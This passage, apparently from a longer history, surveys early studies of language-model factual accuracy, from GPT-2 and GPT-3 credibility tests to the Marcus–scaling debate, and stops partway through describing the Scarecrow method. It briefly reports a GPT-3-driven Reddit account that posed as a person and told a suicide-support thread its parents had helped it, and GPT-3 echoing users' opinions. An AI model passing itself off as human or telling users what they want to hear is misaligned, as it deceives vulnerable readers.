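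Raters were not asked whether the articles were true. For trustworthiness, they judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, and Zellers and colleagues acknowledge that this emphasises style. For content, they judged whether the article made sense, which it can do even if it reports an invented study.

Programs were much better than readers at recognising machine-written articles, but they didn't check facts either. A version of Grover trained as a detector distinguished Grover's articles from real ones with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for the best other detector. It probably exploited the decoding rule, nucleus sampling with p = 0.96, which never picks a word from the least likely 4 percent of the probability at each step. People sometimes use such words, and the chance that a human text of n tokens avoids them throughout is about 0.96ⁿ, which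 is already below 2 percent for 100 tokens. A program that can compute the probabilities can therefore detect the absence of unlikely words as a sign of machine writing, even though the text looks normal to a reader.

### GPT-2's stories about a North Korean ship

OpenAI gave the political scientist Sarah Kreps and her co-author Miles McCain early access to GPT-2 so that they could test it on readers. They published the results in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) with Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI.

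The first experiment used a New York Times article from May 2019 about the Wise Honest, a North Korean cargo ship that the United States had seized for carrying coal in breach of sanctions. GPT-2 received the first one or two sentences and continued the story. For each of three model sizes, the researchers produced 20 continuations and kept the three or four most readable. Around 500 people on Mechanical Turk per model size each read one text and rated it on a four-point scale from "very credible" to "not at all credible".

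The second experiment examined the effect of readers' party loyalties, and the third used stories that nobody had picked by hand. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, a program removed advertisements and similar text, and each person read a different story. Readers rated clarity, accuracy and believability, and the researchers combined the ratings into one credibility score. The percentages in the table come from OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), and the scores come from the company's announcement of the full model.

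| GPT-2 version | Hand-picked stories that readers found credible | Credibility of unselected stories, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | about 66% | 6.07 |
| 774 million | about 75% | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | about 75% | 6.91 |

Readers rated the hand-picked stories from the two larger models about as highly as the original article, and they rated one story from the middle-sized model higher. The largest model was twice the size of the middle-sized one, but this made little difference to the ratings. The gap between the smallest model and the others is less certain. It was statistically significant in the analysis OpenAI published in 2019, but the average scores were not distinguishable in the journal article a year later.

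Even 66 percent seems high given the texts that readers saw. According to the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, the researchers looked for stories with few errors in grammar, fact or coherence. The appendix gives two examples of what they screened out. One story made the congressman Ted Lieu chairman of a nonexistent "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", and another said that DPRK, which stands for Democratic People's Republic of Korea, was the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Yet both passages appear in the texts that the appendix lists as shown to readers for the smallest model. A third text for that model mentions "legitimate game-show celebrations" during preparations for a nuclear test. However, every text began with real sentences from the New York Times, which may have led readers to trust it somewhat before they reached the part GPT-2 wrote.

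The middle-sized model made subtler mistakes. One of its stories quotes Nikki Haley as US ambassador to the United Nations, and another has Ja Song Nam speaking for North Korea. Both had held those posts but left them before the seizure. The links used to train GPT-2 ended in December 2017, when both were still in office. The second story also calls the seized ship the Cheonan, the name of a South Korean warship that sank in 2010. A reader who half remembers the news may well find these names reassuring because they are connected to the subject. The smallest model invented an ambassador called Shin I-youn, a name that is also wrong but might make a well-informed reader suspicious.

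Many readers noticed an inaccuracy or a missing source, but in their written comments they still justified a high score by saying that the story was plausible. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* reports that accuracy scores varied more between model sizes than clarity or believability scores did, but that believability mattered more to the overall judgment. This helps explain why the larger models gained so little. The accuracy scores were only readers' impressions, since nobody checked the 900 stories against the facts.

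Kreps and colleagues found that readers' party loyalties affected how credible they thought a story was, but that reading it hardly changed their views on foreign policy.

### GPT-3's news test

In May 2020, OpenAI tested GPT-3 by asking readers whether a person or a machine had written a news story, instead of asking them to rate it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes how the team gave models of eight sizes the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the news site Newser and had them write the rest, in about 200 words. None of the articles was in the training text. The input also included three complete news articles as examples, because without them GPT-3 often replied to an opening sentence as if it were a tweet.

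For each model, about 80 people in the United States read a mixture of real and generated articles and said whether a person or a machine had written each one. They could also answer "I don't know", which the team excluded from the accuracy calculation. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. A program chose the outputs, so nobody could pick the best ones. To check that participants were paying attention, the team gave another group articles from a deliberately bad model.

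| Model | Correct judgments | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 86% | 3.6% |
| 125 million parameters | 76% | 4.9% |
| 350 million | 61% | 6.0% |
| 760 million | 68% | 8.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 7.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 7.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 6.2% |
| 13 billion | 55% | 7.1% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 52% | 7.8% |

Readers' accuracy fell unevenly as the models grew, and most of the drop had already happened at 350 million parameters. For the largest model, the margin of error (49 to 54 percent) includes the 50 percent expected from guessing, although participants spent more time on articles from larger models. Longer texts might have given readers more chances to catch mistakes, so the team repeated the test with 12 Reuters stories and generated articles of about 500 words. Accuracy was 88 percent for the bad model and again 52 percent for GPT-3.

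The team remarked that factual mistakes could reveal that an article was machine-written, because a model has no access to the events behind a title or to the date the article was written. The article that fooled the most readers suggests that this seldom happened. According to its title and subtitle, the United Methodist Church has agreed to split, and opponents of gay marriage will form their own denomination. Only 12 percent of the judgments on the article were correct.

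In GPT-3's version, the church voted to strengthen its ban on gay clergy, and the new denomination will be socially conservative. Yet the people leaving are those who opposed the stricter ban, which reverses the subtitle. The article also describes an earlier split in 1968, when a tenth of the members supposedly left to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. In fact, the Evangelical United Brethren merged with the Methodists that year to create the United Methodist Church. Readers can notice the first mistake by rereading carefully, but they need to know some church history to notice the second.

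Even for the article that readers found easiest to identify as machine-written, only 61 percent of judgments were right. Its subtitle said that the actor Joaquin Phoenix had pledged "to not change for each awards event", meaning that he would wear the same tuxedo all season. The text GPT-3 generated treated this as a promise not to change as a person. In it, Phoenix arrives at the Golden Globes with a paper bag over his head, and the television presenter Megyn Kelly then tells him three times in a row that he can change his mind.

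OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-3's text still sometimes repeated the same points within a document, lost coherence over long passages, contradicted itself and included sentences or whole paragraphs that didn't follow from what came before. Its researchers had also noticed informally that the model did poorly on questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

The news test measures how well a model imitates journalism, which is also what the training loss rewards. It can't measure accuracy, because an article with two false dates scores the same as one with none if readers take both for a journalist's work. Systematic counts of errors began in 2021, when researchers paid annotators to mark each error in generated texts.

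### Posts and interviews on the web

OpenAI's experiments controlled who chose the text. On the web, the amount of human selection varied enormously and readers often had no way of knowing it. Suppose a share r of a model's outputs is good enough to publish. If the outputs are independent, n attempts will include at least one good one with probability

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

OpenAI roughly estimated that half of GPT-2's samples on familiar topics were reasonable. At that rate, five attempts would produce at least one reasonable sample 97 percent of the time. If only one output in ten is good, 20 attempts would produce at least one good output 88 percent of the time. A published text may therefore be the model's best attempt, from which readers can learn very little about its usual quality.

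The Economist openly selected GPT-2's answers for an interview about the year ahead, published in late 2019. The magazine generated five answers to each question and printed the one it found most coherent or amusing. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist then at MIT, praised the answers on Twitter as more coherent than those of many people, then corrected himself after learning about the selection. Choosing for coherence removes answers that drift off topic or contradict themselves, but it is much less effective at removing false statements, since a false answer can be the most coherent of the five.

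In July 2020, the software engineer Kevin Lacker tested GPT-3 to find its mistakes. For *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, he started each session with a few ordinary questions and their correct answers, then added his own questions. GPT-3 did well on simple facts, but when he asked who was president of the United States in 1600, it named Queen Elizabeth I. It also said that a foot has two eyes and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen.

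Lacker chose the questions and which exchanges to publish, so they show kinds of error and not how often GPT-3 made them. His opening also pushed the model towards this behaviour. Every question in it had a straightforward answer, and the likeliest continuation of such a text is another straightforward answer. Still, many real users would also ask a question with a false premise without warning the model first. (Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis collected errors with their own prompts that summer, as part of their dispute with the optimists about scale.)

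In the same month, Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, started a blog under a false name and posted GPT-3's advice on productivity and self-improvement. He chose a subject where the model's weaknesses wouldn't show. He told MIT Technology Review that he wrote a headline and an introduction for each post, had GPT-3 produce several versions of the rest, and published one with little or no editing. One post reached the top of Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, and the blog had about 26,000 visitors in two weeks. A few commenters suspected that the text was machine-written, and other users voted their comments down.

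Porr had picked self-help because he thought GPT-3 wrote attractively but reasoned poorly. The choice also left little to fact-check, since a post advising people to think less and create more contains hardly any names, dates or figures. The post's success shows that GPT-3 could hold readers' attention, but is weak evidence about its accuracy.

The most heavily edited example was an essay that the Guardian published in September 2020 under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The newspaper supplied an opening paragraph and instructions to argue that people have nothing to fear from AI. Porr ran these through GPT-3, which produced eight essays. Editors then combined what they considered the best parts of each, cutting lines and paragraphs and rearranging others. They explained this in a note below the text, adding that the essay took less time to edit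 than many by human contributors. The published essay can't show how consistent GPT-3 was over several hundred words, because editors who combine eight drafts can drop any passage that contradicts another.

For about a week around the start of October 2020, a Reddit account called "thegentlemetre" posted roughly once a minute on AskReddit, a forum with some 30 million members. At that speed, it is very unlikely that anyone was choosing among the answers. Philip Winston, a programmer and blogger, recognised the style of the posts as that of Philosopher AI, a public web tool that ran on GPT-3. The posts stopped when the tool's developer blocked the account's access.

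The account aroused suspicion because it could post several thoughtful paragraphs within seconds of a question. What it wrote was much less suspicious. In a discussion among people who had once been suicidal, it wrote that its parents had helped it most, and readers voted the comment up. The statement was false, because the account belonged to a program, which has no parents, but no reader could have looked it up.

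These cases became known because someone disclosed or discovered them, so they don't show how common machine-written posts were. OpenAI monitored online forums during the staged release of GPT-2 and found people discussing misuse, but no significant attempts to carry it out. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* adds that more capable groups, such as governments, would have been harder to observe.

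### Why readers miss the errors

Readers have to decide quickly whether to trust a text, and style is the easiest evidence to judge. Before 2019 it was also reasonably good evidence, because someone who could write like a Reuters reporter had usually learned the trade, and clumsy grammar or capital letters often revealed an unreliable writer. Language models can reproduce the style without the accuracy because they learn the style from every article in their training data, while many of the facts appear there only once or twice.

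A 200-word news story takes a minute to read, but it may contain 15 claims, and checking them at two minutes each would take half an hour. Kreps and McCain wrote in *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, that readers could identify grammatical and factual errors and still conclude that a story was authentic. Real newspapers also print misspelt names and wrong titles, so one wrong detail is weak evidence that the whole story is invented.

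Invented details are harder to check than mistaken ones. A reader who doubts the year of a battle can look it up and find a different year. A search for the Congressional Foreign Trade Committee finds nothing, which could mean that the committee doesn't exist or only that it is obscure. Private conversations, anonymous officials and personal memories leave no public record. Grover's invented quotations from British politicians were also hard to check, because nobody can easily prove that an MP never said something.

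Readers' ability to recognise machine-written text now seems to depend heavily on practice. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, asked people to judge 300 non-fiction articles, some written by 2024 chatbots. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article, while people with little experience of chatbots did hardly better than guessing. The frequent users relied mainly on words that chatbots overuse, and also on how formal, original and clear the writing was. These are again judgments of style, so readers who can tell that a chatbot wrote an article may be no better than others at finding a wrong date in it.

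## The dispute over whether larger models would be accurate, 2019 to 2022

Readers who miss false statements in fluent text depend on the model not to write them. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers, philosophers and bloggers argued over whether scale alone would make models accurate. OpenAI expected more data and computing power to bring large improvements. Its critics replied that predicting text, however well, was the wrong foundation.

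### The case for scale

In October 2019, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said of GPT-2 in The New Yorker, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." He also said that if such a machine could predict the next word perfectly, that would be "the equivalent of understanding". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted and disagreed with both remarks in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, January 2020).

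Applied to accuracy, the case for scale needs four premises:

1. Models predict text better as their parameters, training text and computation increase.
2. Predicting text well requires knowledge of what the text describes. A model can't reliably predict how many cookies lie on four plates unless it can count.
3. The improvement will continue at sizes that nobody has tried yet.
4. A model that has the knowledge will write true statements.

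Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the main evidence for the first premise in January 2020. They trained models of many sizes and found that the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, and N_c and α are constants fitted to the measurements. Similar laws held for the amount of text and computation, provided that no other factor limited the model. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so it is easy to extend to larger models.

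If α is 0.08, for example, increasing the number of parameters tenfold would multiply the loss by 10^−0.08 = 0.83, a fall of 17 percent, whatever the model's original size. GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, which would lower the loss by 32 percent. Halving the loss would take almost 5,800 times as many parameters.

GPT-3 followed in May 2020, and the essayist Gwern Branwen concluded from it in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that neural networks develop new abilities when people simply make them larger and train them on more data. Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had not run into the diminishing returns that many expected. Under a power law, each added parameter already helps less than the one before, but the gains had surprisingly not fallen below that trend.

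Some philosophers were also impressed by GPT-3. In *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a 2020 collection of short essays by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, David Chalmers called the model basically a scaled-up GPT-2 and was more interested in where the series was heading than in GPT-3 itself. Amanda Askell, who worked at OpenAI, noted that some abilities had improved less with size than others. GPT-3 still had trouble judging whether a text supports or contradicts a statement, a skill fact-checkers need. She added that the model might be able to do this but fail to infer from a short prompt what the task was.

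### Why a lower loss does not fix the rate of false statements

The loss is an average over all tokens, and few of them decide whether a statement is true. If a share w of the tokens carries facts, then

L = (1 − w) × L_other + w × L_fact

Suppose w, the share of tokens that are factual, is 5 percent and the total loss falls by 0.05. If the whole improvement came from the factual tokens, their loss would fall by 1, making the right name or date typically 2.7 times as probable. If it came entirely from the other tokens, their loss would fall by about 0.053 and the model's predictions of facts would not improve. The power law predicts the total loss but not how the improvement is divided between the two kinds of token.

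The decoding method also affects whether a lower loss corrects an error. Suppose a model gives the right birthplace a probability of 0.10 and a wrong one 0.40. Raising the right answer to 0.30 lowers the loss on that token by 1.1, but greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token, still produces the wrong city if its probability stays at 0.40. Raising the right answer from 0.30 to 0.45 lowers the loss by only another 0.4 but corrects the error.

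A deeper problem with the fourth premise is that a model with the lowest possible loss would still repeat the mistakes in its training text, such as naming Sydney instead of Canberra as Australia's capital. Even if Sutskever was right that a perfect predictor of text would understand it, the model's output would not necessarily be accurate.

The loss is still relevant. Larger models answered more quiz questions correctly, and predicting text better includes predicting names and dates better. But researchers still had to measure how much accuracy improved with size, and tests designed for that purpose, such as TruthfulQA, only arrived in 2021.

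### Marcus's tests of GPT-2

Marcus first credited GPT-2 with writing idiomatic English, keeping to a topic and a set of characters, and handling misspelt input. He then gave it the openings of sentences that anyone could finish correctly with a little thought. In its completions, two trophies plus one made five, and four plates with one cookie each held 24 cookies.

When Marcus posted such errors in October 2019, Facebook's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, dismissed them as a problem with numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network to handle. Marcus responded with prompts about places, causes and medical advice, and GPT-2 failed many of those too. In one of its completions, a broken water bottle left behind a few drops of beer. GPT-2 scored 20.6 percent on a small pilot benchmark that Marcus presented that December.

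The prompts closest to ordinary factual questions concerned languages. GPT-2 correctly continued "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and was also right about Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. Marcus then tried five places that he expected to be rarer in the training text. GPT-2 gave Spanish for Figueres, which is in Spain, but Creole for Mykonos, English for Hamburg, and Spanish for both Cleveland and Trenton. Kandpal and colleagues later measured a similar pattern for rare facts, although Hamburg, a city of nearly two million people, is hardly obscure.

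He also ran one prompt three times. The prompt described a man from Delphi and included the fact that Delphi is in Greece. GPT-2 gave the man's most likely language as Greek, then Latin, then "Coptic Arabic". The tool sampled its answers, so a single wrong continuation doesn't show which answer had the highest probability. Three different answers suggest that GPT-2 spread its probability widely, even with the country in the prompt.

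Marcus did not accept that prediction implies understanding. He argued that Shakespeare's first audience could hardly have predicted that he would compare someone to a summer's day, yet they understood him. For Marcus, comprehension means working out what has happened to whom, where and why. His example shows that people can understand a sentence without having predicted it, but it does not refute Sutskever's claim that a machine which predicted everything would thereby understand. The trophies are better evidence for Marcus, but they count against GPT-2 rather than against a perfect predictor.

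He concluded from these results that it was time to consider "investing in different approaches". GPT-2 had been trained with more data and computing power than almost any earlier system, but its knowledge was still superficial and unreliable.

### The octopus argument

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, argued in 2020 that a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. They defined meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Text contains the language but not the speaker's intent, so a system trained on nothing else has no way to learn how the two are related.

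"Climbing towards NLU" (2020) argues that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, and illustrates this with two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It can keep up small talk, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with a few sticks. The octopus has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to, so it can't work out a useful reply.

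A supporter of scale can answer that the octopus read only the conversations of two people, while GPT-3's training text includes a large part of the web, where advice on bears is plentiful. With more text, the octopus would pass more tests of this kind. Bender and Koller's argument would still hold, because it concerns how the octopus gets its answers, but for the same reason it is little help in predicting how often those answers will be false. A system could correctly write that Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in Florence without connecting the word to a city, and people who understand "Florence" still get birthplaces wrong. The argument applies most directly to situations that nobody has described before.

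Philosophers were divided over what understanding requires. Chalmers saw GPT-3's inability to connect its words to perception and action as an obstacle. Askell asked whether a model has to refer to the world to understand, and thought the question first needed a more precise account of understanding. Marcus called it absurd to excuse GPT-2 on the grounds that it had only text, since people routinely learn about events from text alone. He wanted systems with built-in machinery for representing objects, time and causes.

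### GPT-3 and the grape juice

In August 2020, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reported tests of GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. In one prompt, a person absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. The drink looks fine, and the person, who has a cold and can't smell it, is thirsty and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

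In other examples, GPT-3 wrote that someone sawed a door in half to get a table through a doorway, and that a lawyer went to court in a bathing suit. Its story about lemonade stirred with a cigarette ended with the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. Marcus and Davis wrote that a hundred times more input data had helped only a bit. The number of parameters had grown by about that factor, but the training text had grown only about elevenfold, from 40 gigabytes for GPT-2 to 450 for GPT-3, according to sizes that Marcus gave alone or with Davis.

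They attributed the death by grape juice to word patterns. Phrases like "You are now dead" often follow phrases about not being able to smell something and drinking it anyway. GPT-3 had not inferred anything from the fact that grape juice is a drink.

In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) also published every prompt and result. Of 157 tests, they marked 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They called these numbers "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the prompts to be difficult. They had also first tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it handled well without keeping a record of them.

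A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist objected to that selection. There could have been a hundred unrecorded successes for every recorded failure, so the examples couldn't show how often GPT-3 failed. Because of the screening, all 157 tests would have failed if AI Dungeon and plain GPT-3 had always given the same results, yet nearly half succeeded. Either the two versions differed a good deal or the result of a prompt often depended on luck, and probably both were true.

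The recorded results depended heavily on the temperature setting. Most prompts ran once at temperature 0 and once with sampling at a temperature of 0.7. In GPT-3's continuation at temperature 0, the door was sawed in half, while in the sampled one the table was sensibly taken apart. For the cigarette prompt, the continuation at temperature 0 had the cigarette butt getting stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis accepted as a success, and only the sampled version ended in cremation. The magazine article printed the failure in both cases but referred readers to the full list.

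Nostalgebraist's second objection was that odd stories are likely to have odd endings. In one prompt, a customer who has no spoon tries to drink tomato soup with a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the customer borrow a neighbour's spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, but the prompt's use of eyeglasses was also unrealistic.

The grape juice story has the same difficulty. A storyteller who mentions an ingredient added by accident and a drinker who can't smell it is usually preparing the reader for a poisoning, so "You are now dead" is a fairly good prediction of what a person would write next. Both sides could agree on that explanation of the sentence. But the answer is false, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether the drink is safe, even if it predicts fiction well.

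### Whether a failed prompt shows missing knowledge

Gwern Branwen argued that sampling can prove that a model knows something but can't prove that it doesn't. A bad answer may come from an unclear prompt, a poor sampling setting or the way the text is split into tokens. He therefore thought critics should try several prompts and settings before announcing what GPT-3 can't do. *GPT-3*, a July 2020 blog post on how prompts affect the quality of fiction, also argued that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work.

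There was evidence that some of GPT-3's errors came from how it was prompted and sampled. Branwen reported that its arithmetic improved enormously when large numbers were written with commas. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, better prompts raised GPT-3's score from below chance to over 70 percent. Temperature 0 can also lock in a wrong answer, as greedy decoding did with Clara Hobbs's birth year. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* wrote that this had happened in some of the GPT-3 errors then circulating.

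Marcus and Davis had anticipated the reply and tested it on their own example. They told GPT-3 that some mixtures in the following questions were dangerous and others fine, repeated the grape juice story, and offered two options. GPT-3 chose "safe". They answered that users cannot know in advance which wording will work.

The rule that success proves knowledge also needs a limit. A program that guesses between two options will be right half the time, so a tester who tries five wordings will almost always get at least one right answer. A right answer is much better evidence when the question is open-ended and the tester reports every attempt. If no number of failures can count against a model, the claim that it has the knowledge cannot be tested.

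Much of this dispute arose because the two sides judged models by different measures. Branwen was interested in the best a model could do with a well-chosen prompt, while Marcus and Davis cared about the answers people would get by asking in the usual way. The two can differ widely, as Elazar and colleagues later found when they reworded questions for BERT. For factual accuracy, the answers to ordinary questions matter more, because someone who already knows which wording gives the true answer doesn't need to ask.

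### Frankfurt's notion of bullshit

Summers-Stay compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor who never breaks character and fakes what he doesn't know. In Nautilus' *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020), the philosopher Raphaël Millière described it more exactly as a bullshitter, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of someone who speaks to persuade without regard for truth, unlike a liar, who cares enough about the truth to hide it. A bullshitter may still say many true things if they help him persuade.

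Frankfurt's definition of bullshit has two parts, and GPT-3 did not meet the first because it had no intention to persuade anyone, as Millière acknowledged. He relied on the second part, arguing that GPT-3 had no intrinsic concern for truth or falsity. But a person is indifferent when they don't care about something they could care about. A broken clock shows the wrong time without being indifferent to it, and it is not clear that a language model is any closer to indifference than the clock.

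The comparison fits GPT-3's text better than it fits GPT-3 itself. The text mixes true and false statements in the same confident style, much like the talk of someone who wants to impress. GPT-3 also wrote opinions that were not settled views of its own. In Askell's example, it criticized science when continuing the words of a user introduced as Bob, who thinks science is nonsense, and praised science when the user was Sarah, who likes it.

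The intention to persuade can come from the person using the model. Frankfurt's definition fully fits a propagandist who publishes Grover's article on fluoride without checking it. It fits less well when someone asks GPT-3 an honest question and gets a wrong date, because nobody involved is trying to persuade anyone.

The label is also little help in predicting whether larger models would be more accurate. A bullshitter who reads more will get more facts right without becoming more honest, and a model can likewise become more accurate while its training objective stays the same. Millière's practical conclusion was that GPT-3's statements need independent checking however right they sound. That conclusion depends only on how often the model makes errors and how hard they are to notice.

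### Old prompts on newer models

Soon after GPT-3 appeared, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* tested it on questions Marcus had put to GPT-2. The prompt introduced the model as the physicist Stephen Hawking, a very smart man who answers correctly. Asked about two plates with one cookie on each, it answered, "Two, of course." It handled the other questions well too. The test changed the prompt as well as the model, so the improvement can't be attributed to size alone.

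In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran nine of the GPT-2 prompts on the latest version of GPT-3 for *My Bet*, using Marcus's exact wording. GPT-3 gave totals of three trophies and four cookies, answered that drinking hydrochloric acid would probably be fatal, and gave Greek as the language for Mykonos and German for Hamburg. It was wrong about a set of keys left in a pub, and its output still had water in the broken bottle.

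Alexander counted five to seven correct answers, depending on how strictly they were marked. One doubtful answer was for Trenton, where GPT-3 again gave Spanish. He thought this was reasonable, because Americans seldom tell each other that they speak fluent English, and GPT-3's text then described the speaker as a proud Latina. When he asked for the likely first language of someone from Trenton, the output was English.

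He also retested six of the failures from the Technology Review article and scored the new version at 4.5 out of 6. Davis and Marcus then reran almost their whole collection, including those six, in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022).

| Prompt | GPT-3 in 2020 | Alexander's retest | Davis and Marcus's retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | the drinker dies | right: takes a sip to check the taste | flawed: "not going to taste great" |
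| Table wider than the doorway | saws the door in half | right: removes the table's legs | right: turns the table sideways |
| Lawyer with stained trousers | wears a bathing suit to court | half right: admits that this is improper | wrong: the court may allow it in hot weather |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | "I have a lot of clothes" | right | right |
| Present for Jack, who already has a top | "He will get a top" | wrong: "He will like a bottom" | wrong: "He will make you buy him a top" |
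| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | drifts off to cremation | right: ash makes it bitter | right: ash gets into it |

Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could find improvement but never deterioration. Chance alone would also produce some apparent progress. If each prompt had a 45 percent chance of success on every run, the rate in the 2020 record, an unchanged model would get at least four of six old failures right about one time in four. (The six may have been harder than average, which would make this less likely.)

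Their own rerun found that some answers had become worse. In 2020, GPT-3 had answered correctly that six frogs on a log become seven when two leave and three join. The 2022 version answered five. It also now gave "born in an airplane" for a child whose mother was in Barcelona and whose father was in Tokyo at the birth. Overall, 40 of 80 prompts succeeded, or 50 percent, compared with 45 percent in 2020, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

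However, the comparison probably understates the progress. The 2022 answers all came from sampling at a temperature of 0.7, while about half of the 2020 answers came from temperature 0. In the first 45 tests of the 2020 record, GPT-3 succeeded in 14 of 23 at temperature 0 and in 2 of 22 with sampling. On almost the same prompts in 2022, it succeeded in 8 of 22 with sampling. These numbers are small and the two sampling settings were not identical, but the results fit Davis and Marcus's observation that the newer version varied less, gave fewer bizarre answers, mostly kept to the subject and made subtler errors.

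Subtler errors are an improvement for someone reading for pleasure, but they may be worse for someone relying on the answer. A reader will immediately reject a claim that grape juice is deadly, but may believe that a court relaxes its dress code in hot weather.

### The suspicion of hand-corrected answers

Old prompts are a fair test of a model only if nobody has prepared the model for them. In March 2022, the economist Gary Smith suspected that somebody had prepared GPT-3 for his. In January it had given him absurd and contradictory answers, for example on whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. By March it answered sensibly, and some replies seemed to improve overnight. Smith knew that OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to write and rate answers, and he inferred that they were correcting individual replies by hand.

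OpenAI denied that it employed anyone to edit generated answers, and Smith accepted that he was wrong. The contractors had produced examples for a further round of training, known as InstructGPT. Sampling is a simpler explanation for the overnight changes, since another user who asked one of Smith's questions several times in a row got good and bad answers within minutes.

Marcus raised a milder suspicion in his reply to Alexander, *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022). Because OpenAI kept its training data secret, outsiders could not rule out that the data now included the published examples. Alexander had tried to guard against this by testing a similar prompt alongside each original. His test makes it unlikely that someone had merely added Marcus's sentences to the data, but it can't rule out training on many puzzles of the same type, which would improve the answers to both prompts.

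The human examples also weaken the conclusion about size in Alexander's title, "AI Size Solves Flubs". He described the new version as bigger, but the contractors' work was used to fine-tune GPT-3, and fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters without adding any. The progress from the GPT-3 of 2020 to the version of 2022 is therefore not clear evidence that larger models are more accurate. The progress from GPT-2 to the original GPT-3 is better evidence, although the prompts changed in that retest.

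### What Alexander and Marcus still disagreed about

Marcus conceded that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer correctly, but he argued that the change was not qualitative, because the newer models still had no working model of the world and were still easy to make fail. Davis had just shown such a failure with a prompt about a cow that died yesterday. Asked to work out step by step when the cow would be alive again, GPT-3 answered nine months. Davis gave a longer list of such failures in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), where he acknowledged that he had somewhat cherry-picked them.

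Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many errors in GPT-4 within a day. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. He argued that a model's errors don't show how a larger model will perform. If GPT-2 solved 20 percent of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 solved 40 percent, he saw no reason why a later model should not reach 100. He also put the questions to a five-year-old to show that silly mistakes don't prove that a mind can't reason. The child scored 73 percent and GPT-3 scored 63, though one child is a small sample.

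The step from 40 to 100 percent is the weak part of this argument. A rising score can level off below 100, and scores on factual questions might do so because a larger model can't recall a birthplace that appears nowhere in its training text. Alexander's hypothetical figures concern reasoning problems, where the question usually contains the necessary information.

He gave a 66 percent chance that by 2030 a deep-learning language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. He gave a 40 percent chance that artificial general intelligence, a system as broadly capable as a person, would need no major change of method. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, gave a 90 percent chance that it would need one. He insisted that he had presented GPT's failures as evidence and never as proof. He also cited results from BIG-bench, a collection of tests with 442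 authors, in which some abilities improved with model size and others did not.

None of these predictions specified how often a model would give false names or dates, and few of the prompts had asked for names or dates. The two men were mostly predicting whether larger models would have common sense. Current systems differ from the GPT-3 of 2022 in much more than size, since many now search for documents and sometimes decline to answer. Marcus said he would post a video admitting that he had been wrong if a "GPT-10" that was simply a bigger GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives.

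## The first measurements of errors by model size, 2021 to 2022

Marcus and Alexander argued over a few dozen prompts, although researchers had already counted errors in much larger samples. In 2021 and 2022, three teams compared models of different sizes on hundreds or thousands of texts. Two found that larger models made fewer factual errors, but the third found that they gave more false answers.

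### Scarecrow: readers mark every error

OpenAI's news test had shown that readers could barely tell GPT-3's articles from real ones. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, tested whether readers would notice more if they had to look for specific errors. Their procedure, Scarecrow, works like this:

1. The first sentence of a news article from January 2020 serves as the prompt. A model writes the rest of the paragraph, about 80 to 145 words, or the journalist's own continuation is used.
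2. Ten Mechanical Turk workers read each paragraph without knowing who wrote it. All of them have taken a paid training course and scored at least 90 out of 100 on its test.
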